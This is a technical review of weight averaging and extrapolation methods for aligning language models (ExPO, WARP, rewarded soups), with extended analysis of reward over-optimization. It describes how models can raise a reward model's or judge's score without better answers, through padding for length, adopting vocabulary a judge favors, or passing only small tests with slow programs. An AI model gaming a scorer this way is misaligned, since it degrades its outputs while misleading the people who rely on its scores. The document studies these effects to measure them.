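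They then compared ways to prevent this loss of abilities, including stopping early, penalizing the distance moved in weight space, restricting the weight change to low-rank matrices, and training the model to imitate its starting model's outputs. Averaging θ0 with θ1 gave a better trade-off than nearly all of them. They also tried mixing pretraining text into the alignment data, using up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment data. This did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation, perhaps because even the largest amount was only about 0.03% of the pretraining data.

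The earlier argument about regularization implies that averaging with θ0 should give much the same models as retraining with a larger KL penalty coefficient β. Lin and colleagues compared the two approaches, training PPO models with β at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The larger penalties preserved somewhat more of the other abilities, but averaging gave a much better trade-off between those abilities and the reward.

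Part of the gap may come from PPO, which was hard to train in these experiments. With β below 0.05 the model collapsed before reaching its highest reward, and the researchers kept the best of three runs. Three settings of an unstable algorithm are not a strong baseline. But some of the gap is probably real, because the KL penalty compares outputs only on the prompts used in preference training. Those were requests to an assistant, so the penalty does little to protect translation, whereas averaging moves the weights back, which affects every kind of input.

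### The shared-feature explanation

Lin and colleagues explain the success of averaging with a simplified classifier. Each of two models relies on n features of its input, n_o of which both models use, and each feature fails with probability p. One model's accuracy is F((1 − p)√n), where F is an increasing function. If the models solve similar tasks, their equal average has an accuracy of

F(√2 · (1 − p) · n / √(n + n_o)).

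This is the accuracy a single model would have with 2n²/(n + n_o) features. For n = 20, this is 40 features if the models share none, about 27 if they share half, and 20 if they share all of them. A wider range of features helps because the features are less likely to all fail together. If the two tasks have no labels in common, one model's features carry no information about the other's task, and averaging leaves both accuracies unchanged.

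They apply this to the alignment tax by treating ordinary language tests as one task and alignment as the other. The lowest layers of a transformer represent things like the meanings of words, which both tasks need. The tasks are therefore similar at those layers, so averaging should help most there.

The theory makes the strong assumptions that the features are orthogonal and equally reliable, that there is little noise, and that the network has a single layer that either uses a feature or ignores it. The two real models also both start RLHF from θ0, so they probably share most of their features, and the formula predicts the smallest gain in that case. The formula also predicts that averaging never lowers accuracy on either task, whereas real averages usually lose some reward. The theory can therefore explain why the trade-off curve bulges above a straight line, but not why the trade-off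 exists.

### A different coefficient for each layer

The prediction about low layers held up. Lin and colleagues divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time with the starting model, keeping the RLHF weights in the other two. Averaging only the lowest block improved both the reward and the scores on the language tests. They found the same pattern in models trained with DPO and PPO.

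Another interpretation of this result follows from the first-order argument. The slope of ω along Δθ is the sum of contributions from all the layers, so it can be positive even if the lowest layers' contribution is negative. Preference training may therefore have changed the lowest layers too much and the others too little. A single γ for the whole network can't correct both errors.

Heterogeneous model averaging gives each block of layers its own coefficient while holding the mean of the coefficients fixed. It sets them to maximize the probability of the aligned model's own high-reward answers, so it needs no data on the abilities it is meant to protect. It gave a better trade-off than uniform averaging for all three alignment methods. Three blocks worked better than six or nine, probably because extra coefficients overfit the reward.

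They also tried the method on two finished 7-billion-parameter models. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Model | Win rate | Reading (F1) | Common sense | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 8.10% → 9.32% | 37.47 → 38.93 | 66.34 → 66.55 | 36.55 → 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% → 11.5% | 41.15 → 42.45 | 66.3 → 66.4 | 38.09 → 38.71 |

All eight scores rose, though the sampling error on each win rate is about one percentage point. ExPO moved the same Zephyr-7B-beta in the opposite direction and raised its raw win rate by 0.9 points. Both gains are too small to show which way the preference score slopes at θ1.

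It is also unclear how far back these models moved. Lin and colleagues recommend a coefficient of 0.2, which multiplies the aligned model in their formula and would put the average near γ = 0.2. But Zheng and colleagues found that the reward rose steadily between γ = 0 and γ = 1, so a model that kept only a fifth of Δθ would be unlikely to win more comparisons than the aligned model. The 0.2 may instead be the starting model's share.

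### The step back in WARP

WARP, whose first two stages use averaging to reduce noise, ends each round with a move toward the model that the round started from. After merging its policies, Ramé and colleagues compute

(1 − η) · initial model + η · merged model,

with η between 0 and 1. Sliding η from 1 down to 0 traces a curve of reward against KL divergence, from high values of both to low values of both.

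The curve bends in the useful direction because a step back lowers the divergence proportionally more than it lowers the reward, as in the earlier argument about KL penalties.

In the first round, this curve lay above the paths that individual REINFORCE runs followed during training. At a given divergence, a developer could therefore get more reward by interpolating than by stopping a run early. Some of that advantage comes from the merged endpoint, which is better than a single run, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interpolating.

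Ramé and colleagues start the next round from a model partway along the curve. This model earns less reward than the merged model, but it also has less divergence. After the last round, they draw the final curve back to the original SFT model, which lets a developer choose the trade-off between reward and divergence without more training.

Interpolating between a specialized model and its initial model can't add a skill that both lack. In image captioning, interpolating between specialized models and their common initial model covered only a small part of the trade-off between two measures of caption quality, and covering the rest requires a second specialized model.

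### Models trained on different rewards

That captioning result comes from *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by WARP's first author. Its method is meant to serve users who weigh two or more rewards differently. The usual approach, multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), trains a separate model on each weighted sum of the rewards. Rewarded soups instead trains one model per reward from a shared starting point, then averages the models' weights, with coefficients chosen after training to suit the user.

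The method rests on a pair of hypotheses. The first extends linear mode connectivity to several rewards. For every reward R_k and every set of non-negative coefficients λ_i that sum to one,

R_k(Σ λ_i θ_i) ≥ Σ λ_i R_k(θ_i).

The first hypothesis is only that the averages do at least as well as sending each prompt to one of the models at random. The second, much stronger hypothesis is that the averages cover the whole Pareto front, the set of models that can't be improved on one reward without getting worse on another. If so, for any user whose preferences are a weighted sum of the rewards, one of the averages is the best possible model.

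### Unequal curvature

When both rewards are quadratic, one can check the second hypothesis exactly. Suppose a model has one weight, x. The first reward peaks at x = 1 with curvature 3, and the second peaks at x = −1 with curvature 1:

R₁ = −½ · 3 · (x − 1)², R₂ = −½ · 1 · (x + 1)².

Training on each reward separately gives models at 1 and −1, and their plain average is at 0. For a user who weighs the rewards equally, the best model maximizes ½R₁ + ½R₂. This model is at x = 0.5, closer to the peak of R₁ because R₁ falls more steeply than R₂ away from its peak. The combined reward is −0.75 there and −1 at the average, so plain averaging loses 0.25. If the curvatures were equal, the optimum would be at 0 and plain averaging would lose nothing.

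Changing the first model's share to 0.75 removes the loss, because it puts the average at 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Rame and colleagues prove that this works with any number of weights and rewards, provided that each reward has the same curvature in every direction. The best share for each model is then proportional to the user's weight for its reward multiplied by that reward's curvature.

Real rewards curve more in some directions than in others. If we add a second weight to the example, with peaks again at 1 and −1 but with the curvatures swapped, the specialists are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the best compromise is at (0.5, −0.5). No average of the specialists can reach it, because the two weights are equal at every point between them. The best average is (0, 0), which loses 0.5.

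Rame and colleagues also bound this loss for two rewards whose curvature can differ by direction, as long as both bend along the same set of axes. Let M be the largest ratio between the two curvatures in any direction, and let D be the reward that each specialist would lose on its own goal if the other replaced it. For a user with equal weights, and with D the same for both, the bound simplifies to

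loss ≤ ¼ · ((M − 1)/(M + 1))² · D.

In the example, M = 3 and D = 8, so the bound is 0.5, which equals the loss above. The bound is 2.8% of D when M = 2 and 17% when M = 10, and it never exceeds 25%.

*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* generalizes the result to rewards that aren't quadratic and don't bend along the same axes. Under its theorem, the best average of two specialists falls short of the best possible model by at most C · ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖². Halving the distance between the specialists cuts the bound to a quarter, which is a good reason to start them from the same model and train them briefly. The constant C is hard to estimate, however, and the theorem requires both rewards to bend downward in every direction by at least some minimum amount. But large networks have many directions in which the outputs, and therefore the rewards, hardly change.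 The study's measurements, on models that generate driving scenarios, cover only a few directions. Along the line between its two specialists, the rewards were close to the straight-line prediction or above it.

### How well rewarded soups work

Rame and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-7B, using PPO and pairs of reward models. For summaries, one reward model measured completeness and the other measured faithfulness to the source. When plotted by their two rewards, the averaged models lay above the straight line between the specialists, consistent with the first hypothesis, and close to the MORL model trained on both rewards at once.

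Each method's score is the area between its full curve and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news summaries, rewarded soups scored 0.367 and MORL scored 0.340. On summaries of Reddit posts, rewarded soups scored 1.176 and MORL scored 1.186. The two methods performed about equally well, but rewarded soups needed only two training runs to produce its whole curve.

These tests were fairly easy. Training answers were only 16 to 32 tokens long, and the PPO runs changed the model through small low-rank additions, which may have kept the specialists close together. On the other language tasks, the reward models all measured whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in how they were built. Averaging models trained on such similar rewards resembles averaging several runs with one goal, so noise cancellation could explain part of the benefit.

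Similarity between rewards mattered in the image experiments too. With two reward models for the beauty of an image, the averages beat MORL, and one specialist even improved on its own reward when 10% or 20% of the other was mixed in. The results got worse when the researchers added a reward that tended to fall as image quality rose. In captioning, the averages matched MORL for one pair of measures but fell behind it when one measure was METEOR, because training on METEOR lowered all the other scores. Rame and colleagues suggest that opposed rewards push the specialists further apart and give them more unequal curvatures, which weakens both assumptions behind the method.

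The averages don't quite cover the Pareto front even for compatible rewards. In captioning, averaging each specialist with a model trained on both rewards gave a better curve than averaging the specialists with each other. This contradicts the strict form of the second hypothesis.

The same experiments compared averaging weights with averaging predictions. Averaging predictions worked better for captions, while in the driving-scenario study averaging weights gave a better trade-off than mixing the models' outputs. Weight averaging does more than approximate an ensemble in the driving study, but neither method is better in general.

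### Training each specialist on a mixture

If the best compromise lies off the line between two models trained on one goal each, one remedy is to train every model on a mix of goals before averaging. According to *Evolutionary Soups* (2026), which compares the method with rewarded soups, *Bone Soups* (2025) trains each model on a weighted sum of all the rewards, emphasizing a different goal in each, and then averages the models.

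Xie and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two rewards on two weights:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)², r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

The two rewards have the same curvature along x, but the second has four times the curvature of the first along y. For a user who weights the rewards equally, the best average of two models trained on one reward each scores 0.26 below the optimum (own calculation). If one model instead trains on 60% of the first reward and 40% of the second, and the other on the reverse, their best average scores only 0.0003 below the optimum. These two models are much closer together, and the line between them passes almost through the optimum.

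The drawback is that averages of these two models cover a narrower range of preferences, from about 40:60 to 60:40, and anything more one-sided requires extrapolation. The driving-scenario study gives the same limit for its simplest quadratic case, where averages of specialists trained on weights w and 1 − w are exactly optimal for preferences between 1 − w and w.

### Extrapolating toward several goals

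An average of two specialists halves each one's weight change, so it may give up much of what each had learned. Liu tries to recover it by adding multiples of both changes to the average. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes from θ0, the result is

Σ λ_i θ_i + Σ φ_i Δ_i = θ0 + Σ (λ_i + φ_i) Δ_i,

where the λ_i sum to one. The right-hand side shows that interpolation and extrapolation aren't really separate steps here. The method chooses one coefficient for each weight change and no longer requires the coefficients to sum to one.

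To first order, the outcome depends on how much each specialist's weight change affects the other's goal. Suppose each specialist gains 1 on its own goal and loses 0.2 on the other. Averaging them gains 0.4 on both goals, and adding the two full changes gains 0.8 on both. Scaling both changes by 1.5 before adding them gains 1.2 on both, more than either specialist gains on its own goal. If each specialist instead lost 1.2 on the other's goal, adding the changes with any equal positive coefficients would lower both scores.

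The table gives results for Liu's helpfulness and harmlessness specialists on four base models, using the Koala prompt set. In each cell, the first number is the helpfulness reward (higher is better) and the second is the harmfulness cost (lower is better).

| Base model | SFT | Helpfulness specialist | Harmlessness specialist | Average | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama1-7B | 1.51, −8.88 | 5.24, −9.97 | 4.07, −10.26 | 3.93, −10.02 | 12.81, −11.14 |
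| Llama3-8B | 2.05, −8.69 | 4.71, −9.68 | 3.59, −9.78 | 4.32, −9.63 | 11.64, −11.15 |
| Gemma-2B | 7.92, −9.12 | 7.84, −9.86 | 8.24, −9.43 | 7.83, −9.39 | 11.41, −11.33 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.63, −8.63 | 7.13, −9.41 | 8.02, −9.28 | 7.52, −10.20 | 8.67, −10.53 |

Across five sets of prompts and four base models, the extrapolated model was more helpful than the average in all 20 comparisons and less harmful in 18. The two exceptions were the Llama models on the Vicuna prompts.

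The goals hardly conflicted in these tests. With both Llama models, each specialist also improved on the other's goal, so to first order, extending both changes should help both scores. This doesn't explain the result for Gemma-2B, where one specialist lowered helpfulness by 0.08 and the other raised it by 0.32, yet extrapolation raised it by 3.49. A nearly linear response can't turn such small effects into that gain unless the coefficients are enormous. Something else changed in the answers, possibly something the reward model scores too highly.

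Liu's sensitivity tests are also evidence of curvature. Increasing the helpfulness coefficient usually made the model more harmful, but it improved both helpfulness and harmlessness when the harmlessness coefficient was near 0.75. Liu suggests that the method has found a better optimum there. Whatever the explanation, the effect of one weight change depends on how much of the other the model already contains, so the coefficients have to be tuned together.

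### Where averaging falls short

Liu's results also include a small failure of rewarded soups. By the first hypothesis, the averaged model can't be less helpful than both of the specialists it combines. For Llama1-7B, it was less helpful than both on three of the five sets of prompts, although by no more than 0.3. Differences that small could be noise, but they give no sign that the average scores above the straight line between the specialists' scores, which is what makes averaging worthwhile. On these prompts, the helpfulness score was at best flat between the specialists, so the concavity assumption failed.

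Averaging can also cancel out what the specialists learned. In the *Rewarded soups* experiments on locating objects in pictures, training on small objects made the model worse at large ones. When Rame and colleagues averaged specialists for small, medium and large objects equally, the resulting model performed about as well as the initial one. MORL did no better, so the problem was probably the rewards themselves. With those rewards, perhaps neither method could have found a compromise that beat the initial model.

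*RecSoup* (2026) reports that linear merging was not enough to handle conflicting objectives in recommendation systems. Its method first prunes the weight changes, keeping parameters according to their importance to one objective and their relevance to the others. Pruning reduced the overlap between the objectives' changes, and the full method, with adaptive merging coefficients, covered more of the trade-off than ordinary soups did. Linear merging assumes that specialists can be combined in the same proportion at every weight. That assumption failed here, as it does in the two-weight example and in uniform averaging across layers in the alignment-tax experiments.

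*Evolutionary Soups* replaces the fixed proportion with small gating networks, found by evolutionary search, that compute a separate merging coefficient for each layer from the input text. This method can handle a conflict between goals that appears only on some prompts, but it needs all the specialist models at run time, whereas ordinary averaging produces a single model.

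## What a higher preference score does and does not show

The explanations so far concern ω, but the experiments measured preference scores. If preference training also changes a model in ways that raise its score without improving its answers, extrapolation extends those changes too.

### A useful part and a spurious part

We can write the weight change as Δθ = u + s. The useful part, u, makes the answers better. The spurious part, s, exploits the scorer, for example by making answers longer when the scorer favors length. We can distinguish u from s only by their effects, not by inspecting the weights. Extrapolation produces θ1 + αu + αs, so it enlarges both parts in the same proportion.

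Extrapolation can raise the preference score while making answers worse, because quality can peak before the score does. If both responded linearly, extrapolation would add α times the gain from training to each, so a model whose answers had improved in training would improve further.

Suppose that u adds 2γ − 0.5γ² to both quality and score, and that s adds another γ to the score but subtracts 0.5γ² from quality, since padding does little harm until there is a lot of it. Quality is then 2γ − γ², and the score is 3γ − 0.5γ².

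| γ | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 3.38 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.00 |

Training improved this model. Setting α = 0.5 raises its preference score by another 35% but makes its answers worse, and by α = 1 they are no better than the starting model's. The score keeps rising until γ = 3.

### Training on length

Zheng and colleagues tested a spurious part of this kind by adding one deliberately. In UltraFeedback's training data, the preferred answers are already slightly longer, averaging 319 tokens against 277 for the rejected ones. They sorted the pairs by how much longer the preferred answer was and trained on the pairs with the largest difference first. The table compares these runs with runs on randomly ordered data. Each arrow goes from the trained model to the best extrapolated one, and reward and length are means on the development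 set.

| Training data | Best α | Reward | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of steps, random | 8.0 | 3.59 → 5.82 | 262 → 541 |
| 10% of steps, length-biased | 0.2 | 4.62 → 4.69 | 770 → 810 |
| 20% of steps, random | 2.5 | 4.37 → 6.08 | 294 → 567 |
| 20% of steps, length-biased | 0.4 | 5.05 → 5.11 | 748 → 875 |
| 40% of steps, random | 0.5 | 5.30 → 5.80 | 407 → 594 |
| 40% of steps, length-biased | none | 4.90, no gain | 671 |

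After 10% or 20% of the training steps, the models trained on biased data had higher rewards, so a developer who compared trained models by reward would have picked them. But these models gained almost nothing from extrapolation, and after 40% of the steps even α = 0.1 didn't help. Zheng and colleagues conclude that biased data turn Δθ away from the direction that really improves alignment.

That reading is reasonable, although the reward model may itself favor length. The biased models already wrote longer answers than any of the random-order models did after extrapolation, so they may already have gained all the reward available for length. Sorting may also have made Δθ larger, since successive batches all pushed the weights in the same direction, and a larger Δθ would by itself lower the best α.

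The random-order runs are more worrying for ordinary use because nobody added a bias to them, yet extrapolating the 20% model nearly doubled the length of its answers, from 294 to 567 tokens. The gain may still be real, since longer answers can be better, but it is very important to control for length when judging it.

### How much of the gain survives length control

We can compare how many percentage points training and extrapolation each added to the AlpacaEval win rates of the same runs. We calculated the training gains from the published scores.

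| Share of the 478 steps | Training: raw gain | Training: length-controlled gain | Extrapolation: raw gain | Extrapolation: length-controlled gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.7 | 12.0 | 5.8 |
| 20% | 3.9 | 4.2 | 14.2 | 8.4 |
| 40% | 7.4 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 8.6 | 3.3 | 2.8 |

If quality and length contributed to the win rates in fixed proportions along the line, length control would remove the same share of the gain from training as of the gain from extrapolation. In the 20% run, it removed none of the gain from training but 41% of the gain from extrapolation. In the 40% run, it removed 20% and 64%, respectively. Extrapolation past θ1 therefore seems to have relied on length more than training did in these two models, as one would expect if quality levels off first. In the fully trained model, the shares were nearly equal, at 14% and 15%. The 10% model gained too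 little from training to compare. The exact shares are uncertain because each win rate has a sampling error of about a point.

Length control halves the average gain across the twelve finished models, but the loss varies with the training method. The five offline DPO models keep 64% of their raw gain on average, and the five online RLHF models keep 35%. The reward models used in online training may have trained those policies to score higher by writing longer responses. For example, InternLM2-20b's raw win rate exceeded its length-controlled win rate by 11 points before extrapolation and 19 points afterward. But three of the five online models belong to the InternLM2 family, so these results aren't good evidence about online RLHF in general.

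### Choosing α with a scorer

ExPO's search relies on a reward model, so it inherits that model's errors. In the numerical example above, a search from 0.1 to 0.5 would choose 0.5, although every value in that range lowers quality. The search guards against gibberish, which scores badly, but not against answers that the reward model overrates.

For the seven models whose best α was the search limit of 0.5, that limit may have done more than the reward model to prevent a loss of quality. A developer who widened the search range, hoping for a higher score, would lose that protection.

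### Over-optimization of reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the underlying problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), before ExPO was proposed. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They had it label pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

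With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-N sampling: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for N up to 1,000, and it also predicted results for N up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave higher gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

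Close to θ0, d is proportional to γ, so the first formula is the quadratic model's parabola in another form. Nobody fitted either formula to extrapolated weights, but the resemblance offers a second reason for a peak along the line. The step follows an imperfect reward, so quality could fall even if the network responded perfectly to a longer step.

Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. The gold score at a given divergence was about the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. If the penalty does work this way, weakening it by extrapolation only moves a policy further along the same curve. This helps a policy that hasn't reached the gold score's peak but harms one already past it, even though the proxy score still rises.

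DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also describes how win rates change with divergence in DPO and similar methods. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off but didn't stop the over-optimization, and may have made it worse.

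### Exaggerated gains and real losses

A score can mislead by exaggerating an improvement or by hiding a decline. Gao and colleagues show that random error produces only the first. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected true gain is a fixed share of the proxy gain:

Var(true reward) / [Var(true reward) + Var(noise)].

With equal variances, the true reward rises by half a point for each point gained on the proxy. The true reward never falls as the proxy score rises in this model, so explaining the observed declines requires an error that is larger for some kinds of answer than for others.

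The argument about KL penalties gives a condition for a decline. For ideal policies of the form π0 · exp(γr/β), the expected reward r rises at the rate Varγ(r)/β. For true quality q, the same calculation gives

d Eγ[q] / dγ = Covγ(q, r) / β.

The variance of the reward can't be negative, but its covariance with answer quality can, so extrapolation improves the answers only while the higher-reward answers among those the model currently gives also tend to be better.

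An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how that can stop being true. A model gives two answers 49% of the time each and a third answer 2% of the time. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% a spurious score. The rare answer's spurious score is high enough to give it the highest reward. The table follows the ideal policy for β = 0.1 (own calculation, with spurious scores of 0, 0 and 1).

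| γ | Probability of the rare answer | Expected reward | Expected acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 | 15% | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 69% | 0.61 | 0.55 |

At first the policy mostly shifts from the second answer to the first, which is a real improvement. Once the second answer is rare, the policy can earn more reward only by giving the bad answer more often. Checking the reward model on the starting model's answers would have shown a positive correlation between reward and acceptability, and so would not have revealed the problem.

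Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive exactly how much is lost by training on a proxy instead of the true reward. The loss depends on a factor of exp(error/β) for each answer, where the error is the proxy's reward minus the true one. Replacing β with β/γ raises this factor to the power γ. If the proxy overrates an answer by 2β, the answer's probability relative to a correctly rated one is 7.4 times what it should be at γ = 1, and 20 times at γ = 1.5. A modest extrapolation can thus greatly favor a few badly overrated answers, even if the proxy is right about nearly all the others.

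In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a family of methods including best-of-N and exponential policies like the ones above, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimization gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it does not hold that generally. A counterexample has four answers with proxy rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, true rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1, and starting probabilities in the ratio 1 : e⁻⁵ : e⁻¹⁵ : e⁻³⁰. As γ grows, the exponential policy puts most of its probability on each answer in turn, so the true reward rises, falls and rises again. The conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy reward increases. That is plausible for a simple bias toward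 length, but less so for a scorer with several unrelated weaknesses.

Selecting answers with an imperfect scorer doesn't necessarily make them worse. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) notes that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selecting with it does no harm. Wahi also describes an automated prompt change that adopted vocabulary that a judge scored highly. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at finding defects stayed the same.

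### What more preference data would add

The amount of preference data sets another limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model answers as independent draws from a normal distribution of true rewards with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a fraction p of all possible answers relevant, and training learns about them from M comparisons. They prove that no policy within a KL divergence K of the starting one can gain more true reward than

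σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

A longer step raises K but adds no comparisons. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the ceiling stops rising, no matter how good the optimizer is. Aouad and colleagues tested the form of this law using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. That form explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

The bound depends on the amount of data only through a logarithm, which may also help explain why a little training can achieve a lot. If p = 1, the 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback give a logarithm of 11.7, and a fifth of them give 10.1, which lowers the ceiling by only 7% (own calculation). That fits the success of the extrapolated 20% model, though a much smaller p would widen the difference, and real answers to a prompt aren't independent draws.

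### Whether other scorers settle the matter

The best defense of ExPO is that its gains extended beyond the reward model used to choose α. All twelve finished models also improved with other judges and other prompts, even after length control. If each length-controlled score were equally likely to rise or fall, all twelve would rise about once in 4,000 tries.

This is strong evidence against the simplest objection. An exploit that worked only on the reward model used in the search shouldn't also raise GPT-4's scores, and added length alone shouldn't raise a length-controlled score much. Tang and colleagues' gain on IFEval, which a program scores, is further evidence, although their weight change included supervised fine-tuning.

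But agreement between scorers can't rule out errors they share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging reward models has the same limit. The scorers here are also connected to the training data, because GPT-4 labeled the preferences in UltraFeedback and GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo judged each benchmark. If GPT-4 scores a confident tone or a tidy list higher than people do, that bias could enter Δθ through the labels and then count as an improvement with both judges.

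The gains are also modest after length control. Extrapolation usually seems to have moved answers closer to what GPT-4 prefers, and longer answers seem to explain only part of this. Since GPT-4's preferences overlap a great deal with people's, some of the gain is probably real improvement, but how much is uncertain. Blind comparisons by people, with several values of α and answers of similar length, would give a better estimate than another judge model.

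### What else moves along the line

Both benchmarks mainly test whether a judge likes the answers. Zheng and colleagues also ran six other tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, and found that extrapolation usually amplified the alignment tax. In the partly trained models, DPO had raised scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions, and lowered scores on GSM8K, a mathematics test. Extrapolation made both changes larger.

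The first-order argument predicts this, since each score has its own slope along Δθ. It may also explain why Zheng and colleagues saw less amplification in the twelve finished models, where α was at most 0.5 rather than 8.0 or 2.5. Part of the measured loss may arise because the tests used different prompt templates from the chat benchmarks. But that doesn't easily explain why the same model's mathematics scores kept falling as it moved further along Δθ.

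A developer who chooses α by preference reward alone therefore ignores the decline in mathematical performance. One who cares about both could measure both at each α with little extra work, and might choose a smaller α or not extrapolate at all.

### Rewarding slow programs

*Correctness vs Efficiency* gives a much more controlled example of a direction that changes one behavior. A competitive programming solution must give the right output within time and memory limits. A brute-force program may pass tests with small inputs but run out of time on large ones, so a reward based only on the small tests encourages programs that don't meet the real requirement.

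The researchers built a series of such rewards, in which reward k gives a program 1 if it passes every test whose input is shorter than 10ᵏ characters, and 0 otherwise. They trained separate models with k from 2 to 6 and another with all the tests. Within each setting, all runs started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same problems, so they differed only in how strict the reward was. The main experiments used a 32-billion-parameter model in three settings, which were reasoning alone, reasoning with a Python tool, and working in a terminal. The researchers also ran a smaller comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model.

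They evaluated every model on LiveCodeBench with the full set of tests. Including all the tests in the reward, as in the evaluation, changed how the models failed on hard problems but didn't increase the share of problems they solved overall. With reasoning alone, the 32-billion-parameter models trained on inputs up to 1,000 characters exceeded a time or memory limit in 17.3% of attempts at hard problems, and gave a wrong answer or crashed in 37.5%. With all the tests in the reward, the figures were 8.7% and 49.0%. These are averages over three training runs each, and the differences are much larger than the variation between runs. Over the whole benchmark, the models solved 61.7% of problems with reasoning alone and 61.6% with all the tests in the reward.

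A slow program might also contain a bug that the time limit hides. To check, the researchers reran the slow programs with 100 times the usual limit, then used another model to judge those that still didn't finish. Depending on the setting and the reward, 5% to 32% of the slow programs turned out to be wrong too. Counting these as wrong instead of slow left the trade-off almost unchanged. The strict models seem to attempt faster algorithms, which are harder to get right.

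### Extrapolating past the strict model

The difference θ_loose − θ_strict is then a direction toward slow programs, and moving the opposite way should make them less common. Here γ = 0 is the loose model and γ = 1 is the strict one. For γ between 0 and 1, averaging the two models' weights reproduced the trade-off that had otherwise required a series of training runs. Past γ = 1, the models exceeded the limits less often than the strict model and gave more wrong answers. Below γ = 0, they exceeded the limits more often and gave fewer wrong answers. In the tool-use setting, the share of problems solved hardly changed between γ = −0.5 and γ = 1.5.

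At γ = 2, the extrapolated model also wrote faster programs. On the 141 medium and hard problems that both it and the strict model solved, its programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.27. A judge model attributed about half of the clear speedups to better algorithms or data structures, and a third to smaller savings, such as faster input and output. On problems where the strict model's program took more than a second, the speedup was 1.30. That figure is probably too high, because choosing problems this way favors those on which the strict model happened to do badly. The 1.14 figure is more reliable, but γ = 2 lies outside the range in which the solve rate was flat.

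The models broke down with further extrapolation, often running out of tokens before producing a program in the required format, and the solve rate fell. The smaller model had a narrower safe range, with format errors dominating below γ = −1. Extrapolation scales up the whole weight difference, much of which may have nothing to do with speed. When the researchers swapped layers between the two 32-billion-parameter models, the middle half of the layers accounted for the whole change in behavior, even though the outer layers had changed nearly as much.

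### Control of a behavior

The step past the strict model reduces the number of slow programs, increases the number of wrong answers, and leaves the number of solved problems unchanged. One score can therefore rise steadily as the weights move along a line because the model's behavior changes, without any general gain in ability.

The solve rate stayed flat because of how the direction was built. The direction is the strict run's weight change from the shared starting model minus the loose run's. Both runs learned to solve more problems, and the subtraction largely cancels what they learned in common, leaving mainly the difference that the rewards created. This is also why the result doesn't conflict with the failed extrapolation between the two OpenChat models. A difference between separately trained models can control what distinguishes them, but there is no reason for it to raise a general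 preference score. The KL explanation doesn't apply here, because the training used no KL penalty.

The flat average also hides large changes in which problems the models solved. Of the hard problems, 24.4% were solved at every position tested, 28.5% at none, and the remaining 47.2% at only some. Some of this variation is chance, since each model had only ten attempts per problem, but the overlap between the problems two models solved shrank steadily as the models got further apart on the line. The best pool of five models that included extrapolated ones solved 3.3% more of the hard problems than the best single model with the same total of 250 attempts. However, the researchers picked that pool using the same problems, and on a newer set the advantage appeared only with large numbers of attempts.

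ExPO's direction is less specific because it is the difference between a model's weights before and after preference training. Δθ therefore contains everything the training taught, including general improvements and habits such as writing at length. The programming results don't show that ExPO's gains are empty, but they suggest a way to separate u from s. A developer could train two models from the same θ0, one on preferences that favor long answers and one on preferences balanced for length, and subtract the first model's weights from the second's. If extrapolating past the balanced model shortened its answers without making them worse, the developer could remove much of the length effect from Δθ before deciding how far to extrapolate along the rest.
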